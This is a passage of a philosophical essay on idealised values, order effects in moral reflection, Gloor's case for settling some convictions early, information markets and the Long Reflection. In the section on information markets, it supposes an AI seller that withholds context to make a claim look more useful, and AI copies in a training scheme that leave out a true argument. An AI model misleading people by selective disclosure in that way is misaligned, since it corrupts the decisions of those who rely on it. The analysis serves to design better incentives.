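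An ordinary human brain couldn't hold all the relevant information, so Carlsmith imagines being advised by Galaxy Joe, a version of himself with a brain the size of a galaxy. Galaxy Joe's favourite world is full of light bouncing off tiny mirrors, and it computes something that Carlsmith lacks the concepts to understand. Galaxy Joe says that it is a bit like happiness but probably not conscious. Carlsmith could create this world or one full of happy puppies playing in the grass. If he went through the process that produced Galaxy Joe, he would prefer the mirrors. He can't tell whether this preference would be an insight or whether the process would have turned him into something like an alien.

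### Which process of reflection?

A sceptic about reflection will say that the main difficulty is identifying the right process. Any process that changes a person's values, even a head injury, leaves her with some values. If her idealised values are whatever the right process would produce, we can't identify that process by checking whether it produces the correct values.

Full information may not be enough to settle what an agent values. Carlsmith describes Giovanni, who thinks it wrong to let a child drown to save an expensive suit, thinks it permissible to buy such a suit instead of giving the money to save a distant child, and sees no morally relevant difference between the cases. He has to give up one of these opinions. If facts can't determine what people should want for its own sake, as the philosophers who favour idealised values often believe, more facts won't determine which one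 he should give up.

Some information might also change a person in ways he now dreads. Suppose a novel contains no falsehoods or bad logic but regularly turns altruists into egoists. An altruist who learns that it would convert him has to decide whether an ideal process of reflection includes reading it. He would now call the change brainwashing, but after reading the novel he would say it had shown him a better way to live.

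An agent could let his present attitudes decide how he should reflect, but they may conflict, and a group that can't agree on a voting procedure can't settle that disagreement by a vote. Even if his attitudes agree, they may be mistaken, and it is odd to let his opinion about how to reflect overrule everything else he cares about. He might reasonably give up his favourite method of reasoning if he discovered that it would make him abandon his children.

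He could instead use the process he would choose after ideal reflection, but that is circular. It also isn't enough that he would approve of a process after going through it. If somebody brainwashed him into wanting nothing but paperclips, he would approve of the brainwashing because it led to more paperclips. Adding more checks doesn't solve the problem either. Carlsmith considers letting ten copies of himself think for a thousand years, with another ten checking every step, but finds no reason to stop there rather than at a hundred copies or a billion years.

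### The same arguments in two orders

The choice of process matters less if every reasonable process leads to the same values. But even the order in which a person hears the same arguments could affect which values they end up with. Suppose the donor is about to hear two arguments. One is that suffering matters equally in any creature that feels it, which would lead her to donate to help fish. The other is that people have special claims on one another, which would lead her to donate to help children.

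Each argument has a strength of 6. She accepts an argument if it is stronger than her attachment to any principle it contradicts, and she begins with no attachment to either conclusion. When she accepts a principle, she changes her other opinions to fit it, and her attachment to it rises to 8.

| Which argument she hears first | Response to the first | Response to the second | Where she gives |
|---|---|---|---|
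| Suffering in any creature | Accepts it | Rejects it, because 6 is less than 8 | Fish |
| Special claims of people | Accepts it | Rejects it, because 6 is less than 8 | Children |

She hears the same arguments in either order and makes no factual mistake. Whichever order she happens to follow, she will be glad of it, because judged by her new values, the other order would have misled her.

The order of the arguments would not matter if she treated them as evidence about a single fact and conditionalized on them. Suppose she begins with even odds that fish matter as much as people. One argument triples the odds and the other divides them by three, so she ends with even odds in either order. If order does affect what people conclude, then at least some of them are not treating arguments this way.

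### What experiments with philosophers found

In a study published in 2012, Eric Schwitzgebel and Fiery Cushman tested whether the order in which people see moral scenarios affects their judgements, and whether philosophical training protects against this effect. They gave pairs of scenarios to 324 philosophers, 753 other academics and 1,389 people outside academia, varying the order between participants. In one well-known pair, someone can save five people from a runaway trolley either by diverting it towards one person or by pushing one person in front of it.

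The order influenced the philosophers' judgements about as much as everyone else's. It also influenced which general principles they endorsed afterwards, including the doctrine of double effect, which holds that it is worse to harm someone as a means of saving others than as a side effect. The effect on principles matters more for idealised values than the effect on judgements, because people use such principles to correct their judgements about other cases.

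In a second study in 2015, Schwitzgebel and Cushman again found order effects among philosophers. They made some participants wait before answering and encouraged them to consider other versions of the scenario, but this didn't reduce the effects. Philosophers who said they were experts on the issue, or that they already had a stable opinion, were no less affected. In a study published in 2022, Joachim Horvath and Alex Wiegmann tested expert ethicists and lay people for five known biases. The ethicists showed some of the biases, but did slightly better than the lay people in some cases.

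These experiments are good evidence that expertise and a short pause don't make moral judgements stable, but much weaker evidence about where years of reflection would lead. A participant who has just rated two trolley cases hasn't compared her answers with her other beliefs, or argued about them with anyone who saw the cases in the other order. She might correct the order effect if she did. But if she builds further opinions on the principle she endorsed, she may become more attached to it, as the donor does. Nobody has tested this directly, since that would require the same person to go through a lifetime of moral argument twice.

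### When the endpoints disagree

The donor can benefit from reflecting even if she knows that the order of the arguments will determine what she concludes. Suppose she plans to give her £1,000 to an opera house. After hearing the arguments in either order, she would value the three gifts as follows.

| | Values after hearing about suffering first | Values after hearing about people first |
|---|---|---|
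| Give to fish | 10 | 6 |
| Give to children | 6 | 10 |
| Give to the opera house | 1 | 1 |

If she thinks the two orders equally likely, reflecting is worth 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 6 = 8 by either set of values, while giving to the opera house is worth 1. Her two possible future selves disagree about where she should give but agree that she should reflect. If both valued giving to the opera house at 9, they would agree that she shouldn't reflect.

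Carlsmith allows for this kind of agreement. He thinks few of his possible idealised selves would want to spend their lives eating as many bricks as they could, so it would be a mistake for him to do that. But such agreement doesn't settle the choice between fish and children. It also depends on which idealisation processes we count, since someone could presumably design one that produced selves who wanted to eat bricks.

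A second reply is that the donor can use her present values to choose the process and proceed in small steps. She might begin by getting some sleep and talking to people who disagree with her, and then decide what to do next. She would approve each step using values close to those she held at the previous step. This avoids leaps like the one to Galaxy Joe, but small steps can add up. If each step moves a twentieth of her giving from children to fish, and she never objects to such a small change, twenty steps will move all of it.

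Carlsmith answers that the donor shouldn't expect any process to relieve her of the choice. Her possible selves can advise her, and she can decide how far to trust each of them. A friend of his was distressed by the thought that his idealised self might resemble Voldemort, the villain of the Harry Potter books. Carlsmith replies that the friend would be free to reject that self, even if he would have become that person under conditions he thought ideal. On this view, reflection is partly deciding what to value, so the donor can't justify all of it as a way of finding something out.

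### Gloor on settling some questions now

Lukas Gloor agrees that people have to actively form some of their values. In *The “Moral Uncertainty” Rabbit Hole, Fully Excavated*, he treats deferring to one's idealised values as one strategy among several. A person can keep an open mind about nearly everything, or protect some convictions and reflect only on the rest. Gloor thinks neither extreme suits most people and there is no single correct point in between.

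Gloor imagines an attractive place to think, such as a mansion by a lake with an AI adviser. A visitor can run simulations to learn what she would have valued if she had read the same philosophers in a different order or grown up in another family. She still has to decide whether to alter her own mind, and whether to think alone, which might make her lonely, or invite friends, whose values might influence hers. With the outside world paused, she might also lose the sense of urgency that makes some people devote their lives to a cause. Gloor asks why, if she can be trusted to make these decisions before reflecting, she can't form some convictions about ethics just as early. She may well know more about whether she wants to help others than about how to design the simulations.

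A moral aim such as "doing good impartially" may also have several defensible versions. Gloor compares such an aim to athletic fitness. Marathon runners and 100-metre sprinters train for different things, and neither have to think the other is wrong about what fitness is. Someone who knows the main versions of altruism and is strongly committed to one may reasonably keep it, even though others will choose differently.

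Some people reply that they should reflect anyway, because there may be a correct answer and nothing is lost if there isn't. Gloor accepts this for someone who finds every option arbitrary. Someone with a settled conviction has something to lose, because reflection might lead her to give her life to a goal that she would now consider a poor substitute. The possibility of a correct answer still gives her some reason to reflect, but only in proportion to how likely she thinks it is.

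According to Gloor, a person has good reason to settle on her values early if she understands the alternatives well enough to explain them as their supporters would, or if she distrusts her ability to avoid unwanted changes while reflecting. Gloor thinks the belief that a rational agent must have a complete utility function is a bad reason to settle early. Someone who still feels unsure after trying to form an opinion has good reason to wait.

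One reader objected that it can't be safe to form moral convictions while we are so confused about questions like the nature of consciousness, and asked what would stop him from changing his mind when he heard a persuasive argument. Gloor answered that a conviction is an important opinion that someone is very confident she won't change. Occasionally she will be wrong about that, so a conviction needn't be permanent.

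This is reasonable advice for the donor if she has spent years comparing the claims of children and fish. It is riskier as general advice, because people who have missed an important consideration often feel that they see the options clearly. Gloor accepts that anyone's understanding of the options may be incomplete. The man who doesn't care about pain on future Tuesdays might also have a settled conviction, and could probably explain the opposing view.

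### Paying for information about information

Someone who wants to be better informed usually depends on others, who may tell her only what suits them. In *Extrapolating Volition with Recursive Information Markets*, Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh (2026) study how to pay for information when the seller, who may be an AI system, knows more than the buyer. They use "extrapolated volition" to mean what the buyer would do if she were as well informed as the seller.

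In the first example, a buyer has to forecast an event and gives it a probability of 0.1. A seller knows a striking claim that would raise her probability to 0.4, and context that would then lower it to 0.2. If he earns more when his information seems more useful to her as she reads it, he will sell her the claim and withhold the context.

The proposed remedy is to let the buyer's AI assistant inspect the information for sale and, before buying any, ask the market for information about those offers. It can then ask for information about the new offers, down to some fixed depth. The assistant forgets whatever it doesn't buy but can use what it does buy in every later decision. Keeping this information matters because information about an offer may also be useful for the original choice. Suppose the buyer can eat rice, raw legumes or boiled legumes. The first sellers offer the facts that legumes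 are toxic and that rice is unhealthy. Another seller responds to those offers with the fact that boiling removes the toxins. If the assistant used this fact only to assess the earlier offers and then forgot it, the buyer would eat the rice, but if it remembers, the buyer eats boiled legumes, the best of the three.

Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh consider methods in which a decision can't use information offered to help with it unless the assistant has bought that information. They prove that this method has at least as high an expected utility as any other such method, after subtracting the prices paid, when expected utility is calculated before the buyer knows what the market will offer. The proof starts with any other such method and replaces its decisions one level at a time with the best ones available, and no replacement lowers the expected utility.

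The proof assumes that everyone starts with the same prior probabilities and that the buyer reasons perfectly. It compares the methods on the same offers, so it doesn't allow for sellers who would change their offers depending on the method. It also gives the buyer one fixed utility function, so she can learn about her values only if the model treats them as unknown facts, and nothing she reads can convert her the way the novel converts the altruist. The theorem could help someone get closer to her idealised values once she has settled what they are supposed to be, but it gives no way to choose between the donor's two endpoints.

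Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh consider a different scheme for training AI systems, in which copies of a system add information in turn. A person then estimates how much each addition improved her decision and rewards the copies accordingly. They prove that in equilibrium the first copy gives information that no later copy can gain by challenging, and the others add nothing. But this information may not be the best available. Suppose a true argument shows that the person should change her mind, a low-cost rebuttal makes it look wrong, and answering the rebuttal would cost 100. The first copy won't give the argument, and she will stick with the worse option. Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh hope to prove that her loss can't exceed the cost of defending the right answer, but they haven't.

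### A long period of collective reflection

Toby Ord argues in *The Precipice* (2020) for a Long Reflection, which would begin only once humanity was safe from catastrophes that could destroy its future and would last as long as people needed. William MacAskill discusses the same idea in *What We Owe the Future* (2022). He doubts a complete version will happen, but thinks we could get closer to it by preserving a variety of moral views and preventing any one from becoming permanent.

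Suppose that people would achieve 60 per cent of the value of the best possible future if they settled their aims now, and 80 per cent if they first reflected for a long time. Ignoring any other cost of delay, the reflection is worthwhile if it has more than a 75 per cent chance of ending without disaster. If waiting adds a one in 10,000 risk of disaster each year, they could reflect for nearly 2,900 years before that chance fell to 75 per cent. If the annual risk is one in 1,000, they would have less than 300 years. Ord puts safety first because a lower annual risk leaves more time to reflect.

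The chance of disaster includes the chance that someone seizes power and imposes their own values. The economist Robin Hanson objected in 2021 that preventing irreversible changes for so long would require a powerful world government, which might never give up control. MacAskill sees a related paradox, since people may need to make some institutions permanent to stop anyone from making a set of values permanent.

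The figure of 80 per cent also depends on a standard for comparing futures. Such a standard exists if there are facts about what is good, or if most careful people would eventually agree, though nobody knows yet what it implies. If societies are like the donor, one might end its reflection devoted to people and another devoted to animals, and each would think the other had wasted its time. Even then, both might agree that their ancestors would have done worse by deciding everything immediately.

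Unlike the visitor to Gloor's mansion, people in a real long reflection couldn't pause the world while they thought. They would still compete for status and influence, and anyone whose suffering they failed to recognise would go on suffering. Ord asks only that they be confident enough of their general direction before each irreversible step, not that they answer every moral question before acting. The donor can do the same by giving this year's £1,000 to the children and thinking more about fish before she commits the rest of her savings to a permanent trust.
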